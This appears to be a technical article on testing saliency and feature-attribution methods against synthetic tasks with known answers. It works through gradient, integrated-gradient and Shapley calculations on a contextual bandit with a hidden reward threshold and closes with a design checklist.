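# Testing saliency explanations on synthetic tasks with a known answer

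## What saliency explanations claim, and why they need a known answer

A saliency explanation, or feature attribution, scores how much each input of a machine-learning model contributed to one output. The inputs might be the pixels of a photograph, in which case the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture, or the entries in a loan application, such as income and age. People use these scores to debug a model, look for hidden bias or justify a decision. Dozens of methods produce them, and the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the underlying mathematics, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation.

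For an ordinary model, nobody can look up the right scores to settle such a dispute. A network may rely on shortcuts that no person would guess, so *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the true explanation on real-world data fundamentally ill-defined. Researchers therefore build testbeds (tasks, models or both) in which they know beforehand which features and rules drive the output. They then check whether an explanation finds this known answer, called the ground truth.

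### The main methods on one small function

The model is a function f that takes d features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one number. For a classifier, this number is usually the score of a single class. An attribution is a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d) that gives each feature a score for that particular input and output, so a different input gets different scores.

The simplest choice is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves slightly:

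φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the value the feature actually has:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Occlusion replaces a feature and records the change. The replacement comes from a baseline input x′, a reference such as all zeros that stands for "nothing there":

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Integrated gradients also use a baseline. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance the feature travelled:

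φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The averaging matters where the output has flattened out and the gradient at x itself is close to zero (saturation).

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their real values one at a time in some order, and note how far the output moves at each switch. The Shapley value of a feature is its average movement over all possible orders. With v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S have their real values, this is

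φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. An exact calculation needs 2^d values of v, so beyond about twenty features programs have to sample.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from a network's output value and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it, usually in proportion to what each contributed. The shares in every layer add up to the same total, so the input features' scores sum to the output.

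For the function f = 3·x₁ + x₂, the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4 gives an output of 7. The baseline is zero for both variables.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 1 · 3 = 3 | 4 · 1 = 4 | 7 |
| Occlusion | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | (1 − 0) · 3 = 3 | (4 − 0) · 1 = 4 | 7 |
| Shapley value | average of 3 and 3 = 3 | average of 4 and 4 = 4 | 7 |
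| Relevance propagation | 3/7 of 7 = 3 | 4/7 of 7 = 4 | 7 |

The gradient ranks x₁ first and every other method ranks x₂ first, but none of them is wrong, because they measure different things. The gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed, and one more unit of x₁ would change it three times as much as one more unit of x₂. The other methods measure how much each input contributed to this output, and x₂ contributed four of the seven points. A reader who sees only a heatmap cannot tell which of the two it shows.

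The agreement among the other five methods is specific to additive functions. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each feature ½. Occlusion gives each feature 1, because removing either one makes the output zero, so its scores sum to 2, twice the output. Even someone who knows the function completely therefore needs a convention for dividing credit between the features. All these methods still give both features a nonzero score, and would give zero to a third feature that f ignored. Most testbeds rely on this weaker agreement and check only whether an explanation separates the features that matter from those that do not.

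### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible when it matches what a person thinks should matter, and faithful when it matches what the model computes. It can easily be one without the other. For example, if a network recognises boats by the water around them, a heatmap that highlights the hull is plausible but not faithful.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed how misleading a heatmap's appearance can be. They reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. They took several image classifiers, including Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers. They started with the layer nearest the output and continued until they had replaced all the learned weights, recomputing the heatmaps at each stage. In a second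 test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them (above 95% accuracy on the training set, chance on new data), and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's layers, the heatmaps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards the negative parts on the way back through the network, and its heatmaps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. These heatmaps also looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses no trained model. A person judging by eye would have accepted something close to a line drawing of the input as an account of the network's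 reasoning.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores stayed high when the researchers ignored the scores' signs. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply something by the input, so the input stays visible in the explanation whatever the network does. (On a linear model the two methods give the same scores for a zero baseline. The paper's derivation of this includes an extra factor of one half, which is inconsistent with the sum 3 + 4 = 7 above.) A follow-up on images and text, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients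 unmodified on the backward pass responds to random weights. The clearest failures therefore come from particular methods rather than from gradients in general.

Randomisation tests can rule out a saliency method, but passing them does not show that the method is correct. Its scores may depend on the weights and still rank the features in the wrong order, which these tests cannot detect.

### Why deleting features is a weak substitute

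Deletion tests evaluate how an explanation ranks features. The tester ranks the features by score, replaces them with a neutral value, a few at a time from the top down, and records the model's output at each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall fast, and the area under the curve summarises how fast. Insertion tests start from an empty input and add the top features first. Neither test needs a ground truth, which explains their popularity. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still describes the pair as the common way to measure faithfulness, and repeats its measurements with different replacements because the results are sensitive to such settings.

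But a photograph with a third of its pixels greyed out resembles nothing in the training data. When the output drops, the tester cannot tell whether the cause is missing information or the picture's unfamiliar look. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to measure the effect of this unfamiliarity. They replaced 90% of the pixels at random. The accuracy of a network trained on clean images fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network of the same design, trained on the damaged images, reached 63.5%. So most of the information was still there, and the drop came largely from the unfamiliar look of the pictures.

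Their remedy, remove-and-retrain, trains a new network after each round of deletion. The basic methods they tested, including integrated gradients, scored no better than a random ranking. But the test measures the retrained networks rather than the one being explained. The score is also easy to inflate. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raised it by post-processing the heatmaps without using the model or the data, which cannot add information about the model. They traced the effect to a bias in favour of blurry heatmaps.

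The replacement value causes a separate problem. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran deletion tests on more than fifteen methods and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the value used to replace the deleted features. They prove that this happens even for linear models. Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients come out best if the tester fills with zeros, while the plain gradient comes out best if the tester adds random noise. The test favors methods that represent a missing feature the same way it does. For example, suppose the function is 3·x₁ + x₂ and the input is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4. Setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by four and setting x₁ to zero lowers it by three, so x₂ matters more when the tester uses zeros. Adding the same noise to either feature moves the output three times as far through x₁, so x₁ matters more when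 the tester uses noise.

Picard and colleagues also qualify the objection about strange inputs. In their experiments, 80% of the deletion score came from the early steps, when the images were still fairly ordinary, while 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything the model had seen. The objection therefore applies more to insertion than to deletion, although insertion gave steadier rankings. That steadiness is not very reassuring if the rankings mostly reflect which method gets the model away from unfamiliar images soonest. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also reports that black inputs with no content can by themselves produce high confidence in a class, so an "empty" image is not necessarily neutral for the model.

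### Scoring against a known answer

With a ground truth in hand the tester can skip all this and compare the explanation with the answer directly. Three measures are common.

Intersection over union suits regions of an image. The highest-scoring pixels form the explanation's region, and the score is the number of pixels it shares with the true region divided by the number that lie in either. A perfect match scores 1. If the true shape covers 20 pixels and the explanation's top 20 include 12 of them, the union has 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 pixels, and the score is 12/28, or about 0.43.

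The area under the ROC curve can be computed without choosing a cut-off. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for such tests on time series, defines it with the attributions as scores and the true mask as labels. The curve plots the share of relevant features that score above a threshold against the share of irrelevant ones that do, as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen relevant feature outscores a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two relevant features score 0.9 and 0.4, and three irrelevant ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The relevant feature scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is 5/6, or about 0.83.

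This number makes an explanation look better than it is when few features are relevant. If 10 of 1,000 time points are relevant and 20 irrelevant points rank above all of them, the area is still 0.98, although two thirds of the top 30 points are wrong. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses the area under the precision-recall curve for this reason. Precision is the share of selected points that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant points that are selected.

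F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum. It works well when an explanation ends in a list of features. Suppose a rule uses income, debt and age, and the explanation lists income, debt, postcode and occupation. Two of the four listed features are correct (precision 0.5), and they cover two of the three true features (recall 0.67), so F1 is 0.57.

All three measures ignore the exact size of the scores. If we add a third feature to 3·x₁ + x₂ that the function never uses, every method in the table gets full marks for ranking the two real features above it, including the gradient with its reversed order. It is mostly good that these measures don't penalize differences in convention, but they also cannot detect when an explanation finds the right features and misjudges their weight.

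What these scores measure also depends on where the mask came from. Researchers compute the same intersection over union and F1 against boxes and words that human annotators marked as important. Those scores measure plausibility, and a heatmap can match the annotations perfectly while the model relies on other parts of the input.

### A fact about the data or about the model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "ground truth". It can mean the features that determine the label in the process that generated the data, or the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship. They use the second meaning. A tester who designs only the data knows only the first kind of ground truth, because, as *AttributionLab* (2023)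 points out, a network trained on such data is not guaranteed to use the intended features. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, trust answers derived from synthetic data only when the data is paired with a handcrafted model.

The method used to fill in absent features can change which features a Shapley explanation credits. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to US health-survey records, using age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement but not body mass index. They then computed Shapley values for all five features. Body mass index scored zero when they filled in absent features without regard to the known ones. It received credit when they filled them in with values expected from the known features, because it is correlated with waist measurement and the other features. They argue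 that the first method suits a rejected loan applicant, since only features the bank's model uses can change its decision, while the second may suit a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response. In their simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the second method recovered more of the causal genes from a model that had kept only a few genes from each correlated group.

Anyone scoring an explanation on synthetic data must first decide whether the known answer is a fact about the data or about the model, because the two can differ even in a carefully controlled test. Hooker and colleagues checked remove-and-retrain on artificial data with 16 features, of which four carried information about the label and twelve carried only noise. They treated a ranking that put those twelve first as the worst possible. Deleting the twelve still quickly worsened the original model's performance,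 which they took as a flaw of testing without retraining. But all 16 features share a common noise term, and the best linear fit gives nonzero weights to the twelve noise features because they help cancel it. Scoring these features highly is therefore wrong as an account of which features carry information about the label, but at least partly correct as an account of what the fitted model uses.

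## A bandit task with a hidden threshold, worked through

With two features and one cut-off, a tester can work out by hand both which choices earn a reward and what the model computes. A convenient setting for this is a contextual bandit, a one-step decision task in which an agent sees some features (the context), picks one of several options (the arms) and learns the reward of that arm only. For example, a news site that shows a reader one headline learns whether the reader clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one.

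The task below is invented, and its numbers come from formulas rather than a training run. It can show whether a method detects a planted structure, but not how common such structures are. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) gives a similar caveat about its own synthetic bandit, in which the best arm depends on the user's segment.

### The task and the trained network

The context has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The safe arm always pays 0.5. The risky arm pays 1 if x₁ is above 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The agent is not told the cut-off, and x₂ has no effect on either arm's payoff. The best policy takes the risky arm in 30% of contexts and earns 0.7 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 1 = 0.65 per round on average.

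Suppose the agent trains a network that estimates the risky arm's reward as

q(x) = σ(20(x₁ − 0.7))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The estimate is 0.12 at x₁ = 0.6, 0.5 at 0.7 and 0.88 at 0.8. The agent also estimates the safe arm correctly at 0.5 and picks whichever arm has the higher estimate, so it switches arms at exactly 0.7.

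The true reward is flat on both sides of a jump, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. The gradient calculations below therefore use the network, whose curve is smooth. The Shapley calculations use the exact reward rule because the arithmetic is simpler and the network gives similar values.

Researchers have used thresholded rewards mainly to test learning algorithms. In the toy environment of *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), an agent sees ten numbers, picks one of 128 actions and earns a reward of 1 if a hidden score for those numbers and that action reaches a cut-off.

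### Saturation

The gradient of the network's estimate with respect to x₁ is

∂q/∂x₁ = 20 · q(1 − q)

which is largest at the cut-off and shrinks quickly on both sides.

| x₁ | Estimate q | Gradient on x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 0.72 | 0.60 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.998 | 0.05 |

The gradient falls by a factor of nearly 100 between x₁ = 0.72 and x₁ = 1.0. However, the agent has the strongest reason to choose the risky arm at x₁ = 1.0, and that reason comes entirely from x₁.

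A small gradient on x₁ is a problem because trained networks rarely ignore a feature completely, so the gradient on x₂ is rarely exactly zero. Suppose training leaves a small extra term, 0.06 · x₂, in the estimate. This term never moves the estimate by more than 0.06, but its gradient is 0.06 in every context, which is larger than the gradient of 0.05 on x₁ at x₁ = 1.0. The plain gradient ranks x₂ first wherever x₁ is below 0.41 or above 0.99, which is 42% of all contexts. Gradient times input does not help much. At (1.0, 0.9), it still ranks x₂ first, giving 0.054 to x₂ and 0.049 to x₁.

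It matters where the noise enters. If the noise term is inside the logistic function, as in σ(20(x₁ − 0.7) + 0.06 · x₂), both gradients shrink together and x₁ stays far ahead everywhere. One might therefore try to avoid the problem by explaining the score that goes into the logistic function rather than its output. This works here because that score is linear in x₁, with a gradient of 20.

This does not work in every case. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random ImageNet photographs from black to normal while recording an Inception network's score for its top class. The score flattened out for every photograph, and for most of them it did so at a fifth of normal brightness. The scores before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, also flattened, as did the activity of the intermediate layers.

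The same paper gives an example of a misleading gradient. The network labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.994, but most of the pixels with high gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.997. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the gradients of important features are sizeable early in training and saturate only once the network has learned those features well, by which point the input is far from the decision boundary. The bandit fits that account, since x₁ = 1.0 is as far above the cut-off as the input can be.

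### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients can avoid saturation, because the path from the baseline to the input may cross the steep stretch around the cut-off. In the version of the network without the extra term, only x₁ affects the estimate, so x₁ receives the whole change in output:

φ₁ = q(x) − q(x′)

The score now depends on the baseline. For an input with x₁ = 0.9, where the estimate is 0.98, different baselines give the following scores.

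| Baseline value of x₁ | Estimate at the baseline | Score of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.998 | −0.02 |

All five scores are correct, because each measures the change from a different baseline. At a baseline of 0.8 the agent would already have picked the risky arm, so moving to 0.9 changes little. A baseline at the cut-off gives 0.48, the margin by which the risky arm's estimate beats the safe arm's 0.5. A tester who used 0.8 and expected a large score would wrongly conclude that integrated gradients had failed.

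Zero is a good baseline here only because it lies in the region where the risky arm does not pay. If the risky arm instead paid when x₁ was below 0.3, a baseline of zero would lie on the paying side along with an input of x₁ = 0.1, and the deciding feature would score about −0.02. Sarpong and Commey list common alternatives, including the average input, random samples from the training data and a reference suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of a photograph. They treat the baseline as a modelling choice that every study should report. Averaging over baselines drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 gives x₁ a score of 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68 in the bandit, because the average estimate is 0.30.

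The number of steps along the path matters too. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, call the stretch where the output changes rapidly the decision region. They illustrate saturation with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat beyond that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, while integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give a score of 1. (The paper prints 2, but the score has to equal the change in output, which is 1.)

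On the bandit's path from 0 to 0.9, the stretch between 0.6 and 0.8 makes up 22% of the length but contributes 78% of the score. A program that samples the path too coarsely can easily get this stretch wrong. The correct score is 0.98, but three evenly spaced samples give 0.74 and four give 1.17. The error is easy to detect because the scores should sum to the change in output.

Walker and colleagues place more samples in the decision region and weight each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point, which suppresses noise from the flat stretches. Ordinary integrated gradients give x₁ a score 18 times that of x₂ on the path from (0, 0) to (1.0, 0.9) in the network with the extra term 0.06 · x₂. The weighting raises this ratio to about 60. But the weighted scores sum to 3.4, while the output changes by only 1.05, so a tester can use them to compare features but cannot read a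 score as a share of the reward.

### Naming the feature and locating the cut-off

Shapley values can use a background distribution instead of a single baseline. Absent features are then drawn at random from the background, and v(S) is the average output over those draws. Here the background is the uniform distribution that the contexts come from. Since x₁ and x₂ are independent, v(S) is the same whether or not we condition the draws on the known feature.

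If neither feature is known, the risky arm pays 0.3 on average. Suppose x₁ = 0.9. Learning x₁ raises the average to 1, whatever x₂ is, while learning x₂ alone leaves it at 0.3. So x₁ adds 0.7 and x₂ adds nothing, whichever is learned first, and their Shapley values are 0.7 and 0. If x₁ is below the cut-off, learning it lowers the average from 0.3 to 0, so its Shapley value is −0.3.

These two values, 0.7 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, are the same everywhere on their side of the cut-off, including at x₁ = 0.71 and x₁ = 0.99. The explanation identifies the right feature and would get a perfect score on any of the usual measures, but it does not show where the reward changes.

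The score of 0.7 is the share of background contexts in which the risky arm pays nothing. It equals the cut-off here because the background is uniform. If x₁ were the square of a uniform variable, so that small values were more common, the score would be 0.84 although the reward still changed at 0.7. The shape of the rule can't be inferred from the score either. With the uniform background, a risky arm that paid only when x₁ was between 0.65 and 0.95 would produce the same explanation at x₁ = 0.9, yet the two rules disagree at x₁ = 0.97.

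To find the cut-off, the tester moves x₁ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, keeping x₂ fixed, and recomputes the score each time. The Shapley value of x₁ jumps from −0.3 to 0.7 between 0.70 and 0.71. If there is only one cut-off, repeatedly halving the interval gets equally close in seven evaluations.

A sweep of the model's output shows the same jump without any explanation method and takes less compute, so the Shapley value should not get credit for locating the threshold. It does help a person choose which feature to sweep, which is very useful when there are fifty features instead of two. A testbed should score locating the threshold separately from choosing the feature, including when the model is a language model trained to follow a rule with cut-offs.

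### Two conditions at once

Now let the risky arm give a reward of 1 only if x₁ is above 0.7 and x₂ is above 0.4. A random context meets both conditions with probability 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18, so the arm's average reward is 0.18 when neither feature is known.

At the point (0.9, 0.9) both conditions hold. Learning x₁ first raises the average payment from 0.18 to 0.6, a gain of 0.42. If x₂ is already known, learning x₁ raises the average payment from 0.3 to 1, a gain of 0.7. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of the two gains, 0.56. For x₂ the gains are 0.12 and 0.4, and the average is 0.26. The two Shapley values sum to 0.82, the difference between the payment of 1 at this point and the overall average of 0.18.

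The rule needs both conditions equally, but x₁ scores more than twice as much as x₂ because fewer contexts meet its condition (30% against 60%), which makes meeting it more informative. This difference would count as an error if the answer key required equal scores, but not if it only required both features to score above zero.

The next table adds the other three combinations. The occlusion scores use random replacements from the same background.

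| Context (x₁, x₂) | Reward | Shapley x₁ | Shapley x₂ | Occlusion x₁ | Occlusion x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0 | 0.21 | −0.39 | 0 | −0.6 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0 | −0.24 | 0.06 | −0.3 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0 | 0 |

At (0.2, 0.2) both conditions fail. Raising either feature alone doesn't produce the reward, because the other condition still fails. Occlusion changes one feature at a time, so it gives both features a score of zero, whatever replacement value it uses. A person who trusted this result would conclude that neither feature contributed to the missing reward.

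Sundararajan and colleagues point out that removing a feature may cause a large or a small change depending on whether the features combine by "and" or by "or". In the bandit, both cases come from a single rule. The reward requires x₁ and x₂ to be high, so at (0.9, 0.9) occluding either feature gives a large score. A low x₁ or a low x₂ is enough to prevent the reward, so at (0.2, 0.2), where both are low, occluding only one gives a small score.

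Both features have nonzero Shapley values at (0.2, 0.2) because some terms in the average replace both at once with background values, and the risky arm gives a reward for some of those values. With an all-zero baseline, the reward would be zero for every combination of present and absent features, so the Shapley values would be zero too.

### When the agent picks the safe arm

When x₁ = 0.2 under the rule with one condition, the agent estimates a reward of 0.5 for the safe arm and close to zero for the risky arm, so it picks the safe arm. x₁ decided this choice, since the agent would have picked the risky arm had x₁ been 0.8. Explaining the estimated reward of the chosen arm is a natural next step, but it doesn't show the role of x₁ because that estimate is 0.5 in every context. Every method therefore gives both features a score of zero, and the heatmap is blank.

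The blank heatmap correctly explains an arm's estimated reward, but the question was about the agent's behaviour. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes explaining an agent's behaviour from explaining its predictions of an outcome, and an arm's estimated reward is a prediction. An earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), likewise found that Shapley values of an agent's value function explain the function's predictions but not how the features affect the agent's behaviour.

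In this task the remedy is to explain the difference between the arms, 0.5 − q(x). Under the exact rule, the safe arm leads by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on average and by 0.5 when x₁ = 0.2. The Shapley value of x₁ is therefore 0.3 in favour of the safe arm, and x₂ gets zero. With Shapley values this takes no extra computation, because each input's score for the difference is its score for the safe arm minus its score for the risky arm, which for x₁ is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3.

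With a plain gradient, correcting the target is not enough. The gradient of the difference at x₁ = 0.2 is still only −0.0009 because of saturation. The idea does work with gradients in a less artificial setting. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a driving agent whose heatmap for the part of the network that compares actions is blank on a clear road and highlights nearby cars in critical situations.

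With three or more arms, the tester must also decide which difference between arms to explain. Suppose a third arm pays 0.1 + 0.2 · x₂, which is at most 0.3. When x₁ = 0.2, this arm is the runner-up because the risky arm pays nothing. The safe arm's lead over the runner-up depends only on x₂, even though no value of x₂ could change the choice. Its lead over the risky arm depends on x₁, which could change the choice. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) addresses a related problem with a method that gives less weight to features that only shift the relative rewards of the other actions. The simplest safeguard in a testbed is to name the comparison arm in the answer key.

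### The cut-off the agent actually learned

So far the network's cut-off has been correct. An agent that sees only the reward of the arm it picks can easily learn an incorrect one. Suppose its early trials of the risky arm include a reward of 0 at x₁ = 0.66 and a reward of 1 at x₁ = 0.84, with no trials in between. Any cut-off between these points fits, and the network learns the midpoint, 0.75. If the agent then stops exploring, it takes the safe arm whenever x₁ is between 0.70 and 0.75. It receives 0.5 and never observes the reward of 1 that the risky arm would have given.

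A cut-off that is too low tends to correct itself. An agent with a cut-off of 0.65 would keep trying the risky arm between 0.65 and 0.70, receive nothing and adjust. Most lasting errors are therefore cut-offs above the true value. They are also hard to notice from the agent's results, since a cut-off of 0.75 reduces the average reward only from 0.65 to 0.625, about 4%.

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) describe this feedback loop in general terms in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*. A poor decision boundary can make an agent keep choosing an inferior arm, and more data about that arm doesn't improve its estimates of the others. They built the wheel bandit so that they could make the problem as hard as they liked. Its contexts are points in a disc of radius 1. One arm gives a reward of about 1.2 everywhere. Inside a hidden radius δ, each of the other four arms gives about 1.0. Outside it,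 one of those four gives about 50, depending on the quadrant.

The valuable region covers 1 − δ² of the disc, or 19% when δ = 0.9. Riquelme and colleagues expected agents to get stuck on the first arm when δ was large. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) uses a version of the task with δ = 0.9 and calls the other 81% an exploration trap. Both papers measure how well agents explore, not saliency. The wheel bandit would still make an interesting saliency test because the cut-off is on the distance from the centre, which depends on both features.

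For the agent with the cut-off of 0.75, suppose x₁ = 0.73 and code the agent's choice as 1 for the risky arm and 0 for the safe one. The agent picks the risky arm in 25% of contexts but not in this one, so the correct Shapley value of x₁ is −0.25. The true reward rule gives +0.7 at the same point. A tester who took the answer key from the reward rule would therefore report that a method returning −0.25 got even the sign wrong, although it described the agent correctly.

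The tester therefore has to measure the learned rule before grading any explanation. In the bandit, the tester sweeps x₁ from 0 to 1 at several fixed values of x₂ and records which arm the agent picks. Repeating the sweep shows whether x₂ affects the choice. In the network with the extra term 0.06 · x₂, the switch happens at x₁ = 0.700 when x₂ is 0 and at 0.688 when x₂ is 1. A small nonzero score for x₂ is therefore correct for that model, and an answer key that required exactly zero would be wrong. With many features, a full grid is impractical, so the tester can only run sweeps from a sample of realistic contexts.

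Mehta, Komiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Thresholded Linear Bandits*, give the search for a hidden threshold a formal treatment. In their problem the learner receives no context. It chooses the features itself, as a vendor might choose the qualities of a product, so each arm a is a point in [0,1]^d. The expected revenue is

μ(a) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) · 1[⟨θ*, a⟩ ≥ τ]

where ⟨θ*, a⟩ is a weighted sum of the features and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The revenue therefore jumps from p₀ to p₁ once the weighted sum reaches τ. The learner knows none of these parameters. It does know the cost of each arm, which rises with every feature. The best arm is either the free one, with all features at zero, or the cheapest one that just reaches the threshold.

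The search is hard because the feedback never reveals the distance to the threshold. After enough noisy trials of two arms, the learner can tell at most whether both lie on the same side of it. Mehta and colleagues propose Leftist, an algorithm for one feature that compares the free arm with a costlier one. If it detects no gap in revenue, it increases the number of trials and moves to cheaper arms. Once it detects a gap, it narrows down the threshold with a binary search that tolerates noise. Over T rounds, its total loss against the best arm grows at worst like √T · log T, and Mehta and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee better than √T.

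Finding the threshold is not always worthwhile. Suppose there is one feature, each arm costs its own value, and revenue jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at the threshold. If the threshold is at 0.3, reaching it earns 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 from the free arm at value 0. If the threshold is at 0.7, reaching it earns 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so a good learner soon settles on the free arm with only a rough estimate of the threshold. An agent can therefore perform very well without having learned a definite cut-off for an explanation to find.

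### Bandit tests of saliency with real training runs

Two master's theses from the University of Edinburgh tested attributions on trained bandit agents. Both used AuctionGym, a simulator of online advertising auctions in which an agent sees a context, chooses an advertisement and places a bid. The simulator computes the probability of a click as a logistic function of a weighted sum of the context features, with separate weights for each advertisement. These weights are known and can serve as an answer key, although the probability rises smoothly and so has no hidden threshold.

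*Explaining AuctionGym Policies with Gradient Based Attribution Algorithms* (Chrysopoulos, 2023) compared these weights with scores from DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline input backwards through the network. The agents saw 80% of the features. As the number of features grew from 5 to 50, DeepLIFT's recall of the most important ones stayed high, but it became steadily worse at ranking all the features correctly. The choice of baseline noticeably affected the results, even though both candidates, the true mean of the data and the sample mean, were reasonable.

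The agent chooses the advertisement with the highest expected value, but the operation that returns the position of the highest number has a gradient of zero. Chrysopoulos worked around this by passing on the highest value itself, which does have a gradient. He also tried a smooth approximation for the gradients. This reduced the discrepancy between the sum of the scores and the change in output from as much as 0.1 to around 0.01, but the explanations did worse when he compared them with the effect of perturbing each feature. Checking the sum is therefore useful for catching errors, but a correct sum does not guarantee a good explanation.

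The thesis also has the problem of the learned cut-off. The agents' click models fit the simulator's function imperfectly, and Chrysopoulos notes that their errors carry over into the comparison with the simulator's weights. Some of the wrong orderings may therefore be accurate descriptions of imperfect models, and there is no way to tell from the experiment how many.

In *From Kernel to Permutation Estimator*, Chen (2023) applied Shapley values to AuctionGym bidders with eight visible features. Each feature was a standard normal variable multiplied by a fixed weight. The weights ranged from −4 to 8, and one was zero. The feature with weight 8 ranked as most important and the feature with weight 0 as least important. However, the feature with weight −2 ranked second, ahead of those with weights 4 and −4, even though their weights were larger in magnitude. The results did not visibly reflect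 the signs of the weights.

A flawed answer key may explain much of this. Chen's weights scale the features, but the effect on clicks also depends on each advertisement's own parameters, so the true order of importance may not match the order of the weights. The signs of the weights could not be recovered, because the bidder receives only the weighted features, and a normal variable centred on zero has the same distribution whether it is multiplied by −4 or by 4.

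A related test checks whether importance scores can find the features that matter in the data. *Causal Feature Selection Method for Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits in Recommender System* (2024) generated a task with three arms and ten features. Five features changed which arm was best, two were only correlated with the outcome, and three were irrelevant. The proposed importance scores identified the first five. These scores are used to choose inputs before training, so the result is not evidence about explanations of a trained agent.

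### A design checklist

1. Write down the reward rule, the distribution of the features and the average reward of the best policy before training anything.
2. Sweep the trained agent over each feature in the rule and at least one outside it, at several settings of the rest. Use the rule the agent learned as the answer key, and report its distance from the true rule separately.
3. Decide whether to explain one arm's estimated reward, the difference between two named arms or the choice itself.
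4. Give a reason for the baseline or background, check on which side of the cut-off it lies, and repeat the test with another.
5. Include contexts close to the cut-off and far from it on both sides. If the rule has several conditions, include contexts in which they all fail.
6. Wherever the scores ought to sum to a change in output, check that they do.
7. Score the naming of features separately from the location of the cut-off, and compare any method that claims to locate it with a plain sweep of the model's output.

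## The view that designed data can supply the known answer

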